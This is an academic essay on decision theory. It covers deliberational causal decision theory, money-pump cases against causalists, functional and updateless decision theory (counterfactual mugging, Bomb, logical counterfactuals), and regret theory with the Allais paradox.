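Another response keeps the causal formula but requires the agent to revise her credences before acting on its results. Frank Arntzenius in 2008 and James Joyce in 2012 both built on a model of deliberation that Brian Skyrms published in 1990. Joyce argues that when the traveller calculates that fleeing is worth 899 and staying 100, she gains evidence about what she will do. She thinks of herself as someone who takes the better option, so she should become more confident that she will flee, and therefore that Death is in Aleppo. Her original credences don't reflect this readily available evidence, so she shouldn't act on them. She should revise them, recalculate, and repeat until the calculation gives her no reason to revise again.

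The argument doesn't dictate one exact rule for revising. As Soares and Levinstein put the requirements, she must become more confident of the options that look attractive, and she must not become certain of them all at once. One of Skyrms's rules does this by comparing each option with the average value $\bar V$ of her options, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to take them. An option's gain $g(A)$ is the amount by which it exceeds this average, or zero if it doesn't exceed it. Her new credence that she will do $A$ is

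$$P_{\text{new}}(A)=\frac{P(A)+g(A)}{1+\sum_B g(B)}.$$

The unit in which she measures gains controls how fast she changes her mind. I​n thousands of dollars, the traveller who begins 90 per cent sure of staying has an average of 0.1799, and fleeing exceeds it by 0.7191. Her credence that she will flee therefore goes from 0.1 to 0.8191/1.7191, or about 0.476. The next rounds go as follows:

| Round | Credence that she stays | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
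|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 100 | 899 |
| 1 | 0.524 | 476 | 523 |
| 2 | 0.511 | 489 | 510 |
| 3 | 0.506 | 494 | 505 |
| Limit | 0.5005 | 499.5 | 499.5 |

She stops where the two options are equally good, which happens when $1{,}000(1-s)=1{,}000s-1$, so $s=0.5005$. This is her *equilibrium*.

The theory tells her what to believe about her choice, which leaves the question of what she should choose. Joyce says she may do either, or toss a coin with any bias. Arntzenius thinks the theory tells her only what to believe, not which act is rational. Soares and Levinstein suppose that she tosses a mental coin that comes up "stay" with probability 0.5005. They reason that rational credences should be well calibrated, so if people in her position think they will stay about half the time, they should in fact stay about half the time. The coin seems random to her, but Death foresaw how it would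 land, so she dies in whichever city it picks.

For Paul, pressing and doing nothing are equally good when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, which it is when he thinks there is about an 8.6 per cent chance that he will press. So under deliberational causal decision theory he is no longer required to press the button, but if Joyce is right he is permitted to. That is an improvement on the simple rule, though anyone who shared Egan's reaction will want pressing to be impermissible. Paul also can't stay indifferent once he has chosen, because if he presses he immediately has good evidence that he is about to die.

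### Doubts about deliberation

Isaac Levi objected to Jeffrey that a deliberating agent shouldn't have credences about her own acts. The objection is more serious here, because those credences determine which option looks better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce replied that causal decision theory can do without such credences but that a deliberating agent may have them. We usually measure a credence by seeing which bets someone will accept, but a bet on an agent's own act may change how likely she is to do it, much as a thermometer can warm or cool the liquid it measures. Joyce takes this to be a defect in the measurement and doesn't think it shows that the agent lacks the credence. He also holds that an agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her own acts to the evidence she had beforehand. This seems right, and it helps to explain how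 the traveller can move from 0.9 to 0.5005 without learning anything about Damascus.

The equilibrium can also depend on her initial credences. In the game with three prizes, an agent who begins with equal credences moves towards A and B, and at an even split between them each is worth $9.50. If she instead begins 95 per cent sure that she will take C and divides the rest equally between A and B, C is worth $0.95 and the others about $0.48 each. She then becomes even more confident that she will take C, and ends up with a dollar. Nothing in her deliberation is irrational by the theory's standards.

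My larger worry is that the traveller may pay to flee even though she knows she won't escape Death. Suppose fleeing costs $400. The equilibrium is then $s=0.7$, where both options are worth 300, and she may pay $400 to die in Aleppo when she could have died in Damascus for nothing. A causalist will reply that she had no way to know where Death was, and that if he is in Aleppo, staying would have saved her.

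### The simple theory defended

Some causalists see no need for any of this. Timothy Luke Williamson, one of the proposers of the selective rule, has defended the simple theory against Egan's example. A defender can first point out that the theory never recommends pressing the button to someone who thinks he is probably a psychopath. It recommends that Paul press only while his credence that he is one is below 1/11, which makes pressing a good gamble. The thought that a person who presses is probably a psychopath counts against pressing only because of what the act would reveal, and two-boxers already ignore such evidence when they take the extra thousand.

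*On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* makes a related complaint, that Egan judges the theory's advice using a description of Paul's situation that is inconsistent with the one the advice was based on. We condemn pressing the button because we imagine that Paul presses it, but the theory's advice assumed that he probably won't. The article still finds a difficulty, because deciding means forming an intention, and a theory that recommends unratifiable acts recommends intentions that look like mistakes as soon as the agent has formed them.

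I think the defence is consistent but covers less than it seems to, because the simple theory's advice to press is good only if Paul hasn't yet noticed that he will follow it. Schwarz says in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* that the button draws attention to an easily overlooked connection between rational choice and rational credence. Suppose Paul knows that he always follows the simple theory, and he has just worked out that it recommends pressing. He should now expect to press, so he can't reasonably keep a credence of 0.057 that he is a psychopath. Once he raises that credence, the theory recommends not pressing.

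### Two boxes for sale

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a seller profits from the same instability, whereas neither the traveller nor Paul loses money to anyone. The seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are 75 per cent accurate, and both of them know it.

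| | She predicted box 1 | She predicted box 2 | She predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box he buys, there is only a 25 per cent chance that it holds the $3. On average he loses $0.25 (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25), and the seller gains that amount. He could have avoided this loss by not buying a box.

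A causal buyer won't walk away. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be his credences that she predicted box 1 and box 2. Box 1 is full unless she predicted that he would buy it, so by his lights it is full with probability $1-p_1$, and box 2 is full with probability $1-p_2$. Since $p_1$ and $p_2$ can't add up to more than 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or less. The corresponding box is therefore worth at least

$$0.5\times3-1=\$0.50,$$

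which is better than nothing, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is worth only 75 cents. He knew in advance that he would think so.

Letting his credences settle doesn't stop him from buying a box. If he ends up equally confident of buying either box, each seems worth 50 cents more than its price. If he leans towards buying neither, both boxes are probably full, so they seem worth even more.

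In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer ends up poorer than a one-boxer, but he doesn't pay to play and wouldn't pay more than $1,000 if asked. He can also dismiss the problem as one he will never face. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this dismissal is less convincing here, since anyone who can predict what a causal decision theorist will buy has a reason to make him the offer.

### Could the buyer be unpredictable?

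The seller can profit without predicting the causalist very well, which weakens the objection that no seller could predict him well enough. Suppose she is right only 55 per cent of the time about which box he buys, and she puts $2.10 in the box she expects him not to buy. He still thinks that at least one box has an expected value of $1.05 or more, so he pays a dollar for a box, and on average he gets back 0.45 × 2.10, or about 94 cents. Only complete unpredictability would protect him, and people are not completely unpredictable, even when being predictable makes them lose. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a program that plays rock-paper-scissors against visitors to a website. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 per cent more often than it lost.

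The buyer might also be a deterministic computer program whose code the seller has read, so she can predict its choices perfectly. A causalist who claims that nobody can predict a true follower of causal decision theory has to say that such a program can't follow the theory, which is hard to believe.

If the seller can't predict a coin toss, the buyer could profit on average by tossing a coin to choose a box, since that box would contain the money half the time. But causal decision theory never ranks tossing the coin strictly above buying the box he thinks more valuable. At most, it permits a toss when the boxes seem equally good, and it equally permits him to break the tie alphabetically. The seller can also break the tie by always adding a cent to box 1.

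She can also deal with a buyer who likes to toss coins. If she leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss, he may suspect that they are empty and refuse to buy, so that version doesn't reliably make money. She does better to watch him and empty the boxes if he takes out a coin. Tossing it would now *cause* the boxes to be empty, so a causal buyer won't do it, which leaves him with the original offer.

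The causalist's remaining option is to say that buying is rational even though it loses money on average. This isn't absurd. Someone who walks away probably leaves behind two full boxes, either of which he could have bought for a dollar, so the causalist can say that walking away was a mistake. But he can't act on this opinion without making it false, and he knows this before he pays.

### Playing safe

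The two-box offer resembles the Frustrater, an earlier case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. An agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that contain $100 between them. If the Frustrater, a reliable predictor, expected her to take one of the boxes, he put the $100 in the other. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. Because the boxes always total $100, at least one has an expected value of $50 or more by her credences. A causal agent therefore takes a box, even though it is almost certainly empty.

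Solomon (2025) replies in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that the theory recommends the box only to someone who is risk-neutral. A causalist can allow for risk aversion and take the $40, or say that risk aversion is irrational and that this explains away the temptation to play safe. The reply is partly right, since an even chance of $100 is a real gamble. But an agent who becomes confident that she will take the envelope should also become confident that each box holds $50. Taking a box then involves hardly any risk, so even a cautious causalist will find it hard to settle on the envelope.

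Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, go further and offer counterexamples to the causal dominance principle, on which the usual argument for two-boxing depends. They still defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but they base this on a principle that connects rational choice with guidance and with getting the most actual value. If they are right, these cases can refute causal decision theory without supporting one-boxing.

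Gallow argues in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* that it will be difficult to remove the theory's instability while keeping its attractive principles. Suppose the agent's choice has no influence on whether $E$ is true, and two acts are equally rational on the supposition that $E$ is false. The sure thing principle then says that one act is at least as rational as the other if and only if it is at least as rational on the supposition that $E$ is true. Orthodox causal decision theory satisfies this principle, and Gallow argues that the principle produces unstable decisions with minimal further assumptions.

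### Spencer's principle

Spencer (2021), in *An argument against causal decision theory*, tries to do more than appeal to judgments about cases, which causalists tend to distrust. He relies on the *Guaranteed Principle*. As the blog post *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* explains his terms, an act *forces* an outcome if the agent will definitely get the outcome by choosing the act. An act *guarantees* an outcome if choosing the act will give her a further choice that yields the outcome. According to the principle, a rational agent prefers $B$ to $A$ if $A$ forces $x$, $B$ guarantees $y$, and $y$ is worth more than $x$.

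In a second scheme from Oesterheld and Conitzer, a causal agent can violate Spencer's principle. The seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the two boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He can't bind himself on Monday to any choice on Tuesday. If he pays, he is certain to lose 20 cents. If he doesn't, he can refuse both boxes on Tuesday and lose nothing, so under the principle he should keep his money.

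But he knows that if he doesn't pay the 20 cents, he will buy a box on Tuesday. On Monday he treats that purchase like any other future event and expects to lose 25 cents on it on average, so he pays. The seller has made a *Dutch book* against him, a set of deals that he finds acceptable one at a time but that together are sure to cost him money. She doesn't have to predict what he will do on Monday, and her prediction about Tuesday only has to be 75 per cent accurate.

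On Monday the buyer rates Tuesday's purchase by what an onlooker would expect it to bring, but on Tuesday he rates it by what buying would bring, given his credences about the boxes before he chooses. If he were required to rate future acts as he rates present ones, he would think on Monday that Tuesday's box is worth at least 50 cents more than its price. He would then keep his 20 cents, as Spencer's principle requires, but would go on to lose 25 cents on average instead of 20. A version of causal decision theory with this symmetry satisfies the principle in Spencer's own example, but not in every case.

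A causalist could dispute the principle instead. A gambler who doesn't trust himself may sensibly pay to stay out of a casino, even though he could in theory walk through it without betting. Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves note that an evidentialist would also pay on Monday if he knew that he would be a causalist on Tuesday. But the gambler thinks that betting would be irrational. It is hard to see why a causalist should pay the 20 cents to protect himself from a purchase that he believes will be rational when he makes it.

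### Paying for a coin

In 2014 Arif Ahmed added another option to the meeting with Death. For a fee, the traveller can let a truly random coin choose her city. Death can foresee that she will toss the coin but not how it will land, so tossing it gives her an even chance of survival wherever he is.

Suppose the coin costs $10 and everything else is as before. Counting the dollar for the journey, which she pays half the time, tossing it is worth

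$$0.5\times1{,}000-0.5\times1-10=489.5.$$

Under the evidential rule, this is far better than staying, which is worth 0, or fleeing, which is worth −1. She should therefore pay, even if the price were much higher.

A causal agent won't pay any price for the coin. The values of staying and fleeing, $1{,}000(1-s)$ and $1{,}000s-1$, always average 499.5, so at least one of them is 499.5 or more, which beats the coin's 489.5. At equilibrium both cities are worth exactly 499.5, and the coin seems to be a way of paying $10 for something she can do for free. She therefore picks a city herself and finds Death there.

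Two-boxers answered the argument from riches by saying that they never had a million dollars in front of them. The traveller can't say the same, because there was a safe city and she was free to go to it. Nor can she use dominance to defend refusing the coin. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor did. Here the coin is worth 489.5 whether Death is in Damascus or Aleppo, while going to either city gets her killed if Death is there. She knows that one of the cities is a better choice than the coin, but she doesn't know which.

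Soares and Levinstein conclude that causal decision theory recognises too few kinds of dependence. In their own theory, functional decision theory, Death's forecast depends on how she decides, so without the coin she stays in Damascus and keeps her dollar.

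## Counterfactuals about policies and programs

Soares and Levinstein think Death predicts the traveller's decision by working through her reasoning himself, so they treat his forecast as depending on that decision. Since both she and Death carry out the same reasoning, she should ask what would happen if that reasoning led to Aleppo whoever carried it out.

Artificial intelligence researchers have developed most of this proposal. They think about programs, which can run in many copies and whose code others can read. An example on LessWrong is a language model that plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against another instance of itself, after learning that most instances make the same choice.

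### Subjunctive dependence

Two working calculators must give the same answer to the same sum, although neither influences the other. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) call this link *subjunctive dependence*. They count causal dependence as a special case, but statistical correlation alone isn't enough. The systems don't need a shared origin, since two species could arrive at the same decision theory independently.

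In *functional decision theory* (FDT), the agent intervenes, in Pearl's sense, on the output of her decision procedure instead of on her act. If $F$ is the procedure's output for the problem she faces, the value of an act is

$$V_{\text{func}}(A)=\sum_S P(S\mid do(F=A))\,U(A\,\&\,S).$$

In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from $F$ to her act and to the prediction. If the predictor's version of her procedure matches hers 99 per cent of the time, the box is full with probability 0.99 when she sets $F$ to one-boxing and 0.01 when she sets it to two-boxing. The expected payoff is then $979,000 higher for one-boxing, as under the evidential rule.

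In the Damascus case, Death is in whichever city $F$ selects, so she stays and saves the dollar. Her credence about what she will do doesn't enter the calculation, so the instability disappears.

FDT and the evidential rule come apart in a blackmail case. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter if and only if exactly one of these holds:

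- She has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- She has termites and won't pay.

She learns all this from the letter. Once she has it, paying would mean that she has no termites, so under the evidential rule she pays. But her procedure's output affects only whether she gets a letter, not whether she has termites. People who pay have termites just as often as people who refuse, and they also lose $1,000 whenever their house is sound. She therefore refuses under FDT, as she does under causal decision theory.

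Lesion cases need more care because $F$ is the output of a fixed mathematical function, which a lesion can't change. A lesion can only change how often the agent's behaviour follows that function. Soares and Levinstein discuss a case of Joyce's in which 20 per cent of people have a lesion that makes them likely to shoot at a tyrant and certain to miss. Shooting is worth −30 with the lesion and 10 without it. In one version of the case, the lesion sometimes makes people shoot automatically, whatever $F$ is. In the remaining cases $F$ is no evidence about the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and the agent should shoot. They admit that other versions can lead to other answers.

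### Choosing by one's original credences

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) had already described a more radical rule. The agent is a program that receives an input $x$, consisting of everything it remembers and perceives, and returns an output $y$. The universe is a larger program that runs the agent as a part. Since the agent may not know which program the universe is, it considers a list of them. Let $E$ be a list of *execution histories*, one for each program, recording everything that happens as the program runs. The agent returns the $y$ that maximises

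$$V_{\text{Dai}}(y)=\sum_E P_y(E)\,U(E),$$

where $P_y(E)$ is the probability of $E$ on the supposition that the agent returns $y$ whenever it receives $x$. In the simplest case, $U(E)$ adds up the utilities of the separate histories, weighted by the agent's original credences in the programs.

The agent never lowers those credences in response to $x$. It can still learn, because it can return different outputs for different inputs. In one of Dai's examples, it must state the probability that the next ball from an urn will be red, and the best outputs are those that ordinary updating would give.

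This rule chooses the output for one input at a time. Suppose two copies of an agent see different numbers and win only if they give different answers. Each knows that they reason alike, but neither can work out from this which answer to give. Dai later revised the rule so that the agent chooses a whole *policy*, which assigns an output to every possible input. The copies can then both follow the policy "answer A on seeing 1 and B on seeing 2". *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) sets out both versions of the rule formally.

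### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, provided he predicts you would have paid on tails. You hear about this only after the coin has landed tails, so you could not commit to paying beforehand, and you will never meet Omega again.

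| | Value of the policy before the toss | Value of the act after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 |

Under Dai's rule you pay, because your original credences still give heads a half. Omega doesn't have to be perfect. If his predictions are right with probability $q$, paying is the better policy when

$$5{,}000q-50>5{,}000(1-q),$$

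that is, when $q$ exceeds 0.505.

Causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse, because once the coin has landed tails, paying neither causes you to get the $10,000 nor is evidence that you will. Yet, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, both would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked beforehand. An FDT agent also refuses if $P$ already includes that the coin landed tails. But Yudkowsky and Soares let their agent consider worlds in which she would have observed something else, so she pays.

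A symmetric version makes paying look better. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. People who pay always end up $9,900 richer, and people who refuse always get nothing. Neither side of the coin is unlucky now, so it is harder to say that payers do well only in a situation you aren't in. A causalist can still answer that what you would have done had the coin landed the other way is already settled, so paying now just loses $100.

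The policy's value also depends on situations you may never meet. A comment on Nesov's post imagines a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the chance of meeting him instead of Omega is $p$, a policy of paying is worth $4{,}950(1-p)$ and a policy of refusing is worth $10{,}000p$, so refusing is the better policy if $p$ is above about a third. If you never update, meeting Omega doesn't change this calculation, so you need to know which of your past credences count as the original ones, and for a person the answer isn't obvious.

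Abram Demski, a defender of these theories, argues that causal and evidential agents would often choose to replace their own rules with an updateless one for later problems, while an updateless agent would keep its rule. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents using several updateless rules preserve their properties over time. This stability matters to someone designing an agent, but a causalist can accept the argument for it and still think that you should keep your $100 after tails, just as a two-boxer can admire the disposition to take one box. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a 2026 post, suggests treating the reason to pay as a reason to cooperate with one's past self, and places that reason outside decision theory.

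### Accepting a certain loss

By the same reasoning, people should sometimes accept much worse losses than $100. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and knows that nobody will ever blackmail him again. Under FDT he should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since the man is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

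William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, offers a more extreme case called *Bomb*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and taking Right costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if the prediction was that she would take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and a note confirms the prediction that she would take Right.

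Under FDT, the agent takes Left. If burning to death is as bad as losing $B$ dollars, a policy of taking Left costs $B\times10^{-24}$ dollars on average, and a policy of taking Right costs $100. Left is the better policy unless $B$ exceeds $10^{26}$. But the agent can see the bomb, and MacAskill holds that someone who is certain of each option's outcome should take the option with the best one. FDT violates this principle.

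In the comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski replies that we should judge a choice by the probabilities given in the problem. Those who would take Left almost never find a bomb there. He compares a complaint about the rare exception to a gambler's complaint after losing a bet at excellent odds. But the comparison leaves out the important fact that the agent hasn't yet touched either box, whereas the gambler can't take back his bet.

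Dai adds that the case is ambiguous. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, the best policy is to take Left when it looks empty and Right when Left contains a bomb, so Dai's rule gives MacAskill's answer. If the simulated agent saw the same bomb and note, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. Someone who cared only about *herself*, whichever of the two she is, would still take Right. Dai's utilities apply to whole histories and don't mark one individual as "me", so they can't represent this kind of selfishness. He concedes that this may be a problem for a theory meant to advise humans.

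Yudkowsky and Soares mainly defend FDT by arguing that its followers end up with more utility. Schwarz tests this claim with the example of a man deciding whether to have children. The man is sure having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist, and he thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't", he would probably never have been born, so under FDT he has children and is miserable, while someone in his position who follows causal decision theory has none and is happier.

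Defenders restrict their claim to "fair" problems. For updateless theories, the Alignment Forum defines these as problems in which the payoff depends only on what the agent would do given each possible input. This excludes problems in which someone punishes agents just for following FDT. But it allows the payoff to depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise, which causalists consider irrelevant, so success on fair problems can't settle the dispute.

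### When two processes run the same procedure

FDT also depends on there being a fact about which predictors are running the agent's procedure. MacAskill points out that few predictors would need to run it. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, someone could predict an agent's choice better than chance from nationality alone. The prediction and the choice then appear to be merely correlated, so FDT seems to recommend two-boxing. But the usual case for one-boxing doesn't depend on how the predictor works. Demski is willing to accept two-boxing with such weak predictors.

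Even with a full simulation, it can be unclear which algorithm is being run. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours except that it shows a minus sign when ours doesn't and omits it when ours does. If the foreigners read the minus sign as we do, the calculator computes the negative of each answer, but if they use it to mark positive numbers, it computes what ours does. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which algorithm it runs. Under a loose enough standard for running an algorithm, part of the American economy might even count as running the agent's procedure, and she would then have to suppose that the economy changes with her choice.

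He adds that a tiny change in a predictor's workings could switch FDT's advice. Demski answers that all theories of expected utility have points at which the advice switches. At an ordinary switching point, though, the two options are almost equally good. Here one-boxing would go from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $979,000 better. Uncertainty could smooth the jump. If the agent has credence $r$ that the predictor runs her procedure, and otherwise treats the contents as fixed, one-boxing is better when

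$$979{,}000\,r>1{,}000\,(1-r),$$

or when $r$ is above about 0.1 per cent. But this helps only if there is a fact for her to be uncertain about. Demski thinks we need such facts anyway, for instance to say which physical systems are conscious. That will persuade only people who already think that consciousness is a matter of computation.

### Supposing that a program does what it doesn't do

Suppose the agent's procedure in fact outputs "one box". That is a mathematical truth about the procedure, like the answer to a sum, so it is true in every possible history. To evaluate two-boxing, an agent who follows FDT must still suppose that the procedure outputs "two box". A counterfactual with an impossible supposition like this is called a *logical counterfactual*.

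The usual theories of counterfactuals don't help with impossible suppositions. On Lewis's account, every counterfactual about an impossible supposition is trivially true, so it is true both that the box would have been empty if the procedure had output "two boxes" and that it would have been full. Schwarz notes that mathematicians reason in a similar way when they suppose something false in order to derive a contradiction.

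He also doubts that the agent's probabilities would stay coherent under the supposition. An agent who supposes a false output presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic. But basic arithmetic can entail the true output, and coherent probabilities can't give 1 to some premises and 0 to what follows from them. It is also unclear what else should change when the agent supposes a different output for one problem, including whether the procedure's outputs for other problems should change. If they do, FDT could recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

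Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that they have no full theory of these suppositions, or of when two procedures are similar enough to vary together. They rely on the rule that all copies of a function change their output together, which is enough for their examples. Dai likewise left $P_y$ to an unspecified "mathematical intuition".

In one approach, an agent who has not yet worked out what her procedure will output assigns credences to the possible outputs, as she could for a distant digit of π, and conditions on each one. According to LessWrong, Dai hopes for a theory of this kind. *Logical induction*, a method for assigning credences to unproved mathematical statements, makes part of the approach precise. Demski considers this real progress, but says that the resulting conditionals are closer to evidential ones and match FDT only in some problems. The approach also runs into difficulty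 if the agent can prove what she will do, since she then has no credence left in the alternatives.

In modal updateless decision theory, what counts as possible depends on what the agent can prove. Demski cites it as a toy model in which a deterministic program has well-defined options. He also points out that one can treat many of the disputed cases as single-player games and choose the strategy that is best from the start of the game, without using logical counterfactuals. This clearly defines "best policy", but whoever sets up the game must first decide which predictions vary with the player's strategy.

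Schwarz questions whether the supposition has to be impossible. An agent could suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes two boxes, which is false of her but true of other possible agents. In a similar proposal, a program supposes that its source code was different. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, keeps causal dependence but applies it to policies, because predictors and simulations respond to how an agent would act. These proposals are promising ways to avoid the logical problem, but they give up the idea that the agent controls what a fixed function outputs. Barnett's agent must also refuse to condition on some of her observations, so anyone who objects to paying Omega will object here too.

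Demski suspects that causal decision theory has the same problem, since a physical world may itself be a mathematical object. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly object that a causalist imagines the act changing while the agent's decision function stays the same. Schwarz replies that when a causalist imagines the agent taking one box, the agent's decision procedure leads to one-boxing in that scenario too. That seems right if the agent could have had a slightly different brain or program. The causalist needs only a possible history in which this agent chooses differently, whereas FDT also requires determining what else would have changed with the function. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes the lack of any method for detecting those dependencies from raw data as the theory's biggest open problem.

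## Regret and the value of outcomes that did not happen

The rules compared so far give different probabilities to the histories an act might bring about, but they all take the utilities of those histories as given. Most of the examples also measure utility in money, as if a prize were worth the same whatever the agent had given up for it. In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) describe someone who turns down a dull, secure job for an exciting, risky one and ends up unemployed. She may find unemployment worse because she could have had the secure job.

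Psychologists have found many ways in which outcomes that did not happen affect how people feel. Byrne (2016) reports in the review *Counterfactual Thought* that observers judged Olympic silver medallists to look unhappier than bronze medallists at the moment they learned their places. Comparing a bad outcome with a worse one can also make it easier to bear. Tourists who survived the 2004 tsunami in Southeast Asia thought far more about how things could have been worse than about how they could have been better, and saw themselves as lucky.

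### Regret theory

In 1982 David Bell, and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed theories of choice that include such comparisons. Bell suggested in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* that expected utility theory may seem to fail only because money is not a sufficient description of an outcome. Suppose options $A$ and $B$ would pay $x_s$ and $y_s$ in state $s$. In a simple version of *regret theory*, the value of choosing $A$ when $B$ is the alternative is

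$$V(A\text{ over }B)=\sum_s P(s)\,\big[x_s+R(x_s-y_s)\big].$$

The function $R$ is negative when the other option would have paid more (regret) and positive or zero when it would have paid less (rejoicing). Loomes and Sugden use the utility of the money instead of the amount.

Suppose an agent can take $2,000 or accept a gamble with a 0.8 chance of $2,600 and a 0.2 chance of nothing. The gamble pays $2,080 on average. Assume she feels no rejoicing and that regret lowers the value of her outcome by the square of the shortfall divided by 4,000. Missing out on $600 then lowers the value by 90, and missing out on $2,000 lowers it by 1,000.

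| | Gamble would win (0.8) | Gamble would lose (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the $2,000 | 2,000 − 90 | 2,000 | 1,928 |
| Gamble | 2,600 | 0 − 1,000 | 1,880 |

She takes the $2,000 because she regrets a large shortfall disproportionately more than a small one. If her regret were proportional to the shortfall, she would still gamble.

### The Allais choices

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that many people make in a way expected utility theory can't explain. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) uses a later version by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects chose $3,000 for certain over a 0.8 chance of $4,000, but most then chose a 0.2 chance of $4,000 over a 0.25 chance of $3,000.

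The second choice is the first with both chances of winning divided by four. Set the utility of winning nothing at 0. The first majority then requires

$$u(3{,}000)>0.8\,u(4{,}000),$$

and the second requires $0.25\,u(3{,}000)<0.2\,u(4{,}000)$, which is the same as

$$u(3{,}000)<0.8\,u(4{,}000).$$

No utility of money satisfies both, however strongly it reflects an aversion to risk.

Bell's function can fit both majorities. It sets $R(r)=1-e^{-\lambda r}$, where a larger $\lambda$ makes regret grow faster. Assume that separate draws settle the two gambles in each pair, and let $\lambda$ be 0.003, a value that Koch and colleagues mention:

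| Option | Average payoff | Value by Bell's function |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 3,000 | 2,985 |
| 0.8 chance of $4,000 | 3,200 | 1,580 |
| 0.25 chance of $3,000 | 750 | −23,664 |
| 0.2 chance of $4,000 | 800 | −820 |

In the first pair, the gambler risks missing a certain $3,000. In the second pair, either choice may lead to regret, and missing $4,000 is much worse than missing $3,000.

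This $\lambda$ is psychologically implausible because it makes missing $4,000 as bad as losing about $163,000, while rejoicing is never worth more than a dollar. But the explanation doesn't depend on such extreme feelings. With the milder regret of the earlier example, the values are 2,800 and 2,750 for the first pair and 137.5 and 350 for the second, so the agent still makes both popular choices.

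### Looking for regret in choices

Regret theory makes a surprising prediction about the second pair. Suppose a single draw from 100 tickets now settles both gambles:

| | Tickets 1–20 | Tickets 21–25 | Tickets 26–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 chance of $4,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.25 chance of $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $0 |

Each gamble offers the same chances as before, so their expected utilities are unchanged. But someone who chooses the $3,000 gamble can no longer win nothing when the other gamble would have paid $4,000. With the milder regret function, the $3,000 gamble is now worth 700 and the $4,000 gamble 687.5, so the agent switches to the $3,000 gamble.

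Economists call such effects *juxtaposition effects* because they depend on which outcomes share a state. Starmer and Sugden (1989) tested for them with choices like Kahneman and Tversky's, some involving real gains and others real losses. They found that changing the juxtaposition shifted people's choices in the direction regret theory predicts.

The same authors later found a problem with this kind of evidence. People may give an outcome more weight when it appears in more columns, even if its total probability is the same. In the ticket table, $3,000 appears in two columns and $4,000 in only one. If each gamble had its own draw, a full table would need four columns, and each prize would appear in two of them. Someone who gave more weight to prizes listed more often would therefore find the $3,000 gamble relatively more attractive with shared tickets than with separate draws. Regret theory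 predicts the same difference, but this person would show it without feeling any regret.

In *Testing for juxtaposition and event-splitting effects*, Starmer and Sugden (1993) tested for the two effects independently and concluded that the juxtaposition effects in earlier experiments were largely due to event-splitting. This seriously weakens the case for regret theory, because its predictions about juxtaposition are the ones that differ most clearly from those of theories based only on the probabilities of the prizes.

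Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue measured people's regret functions in an experiment that controlled for event-splitting, and still found that large shortfalls count disproportionately. They also observed some deviations from regret theory, which they attribute to mental shortcuts and to people judging outcomes against a reference point. Even juxtaposition effects that remain after such controls wouldn't prove that people feel regret, because attention could also explain them. In *salience theory*, people compare the outcomes within each state because large contrasts attract their attention, and Herweg and Müller (2019) prove that this theory is mathematically a special case of regret theory.

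Byrne describes more direct evidence from a study in which children made a choice and then learned that the option they had declined would have been better. Children as young as seven who felt regret were more likely to switch to a different choice than those who didn't. But they were reacting to regret they had already felt, whereas regret theory concerns people who anticipate it, which Byrne says children learn to do only later.

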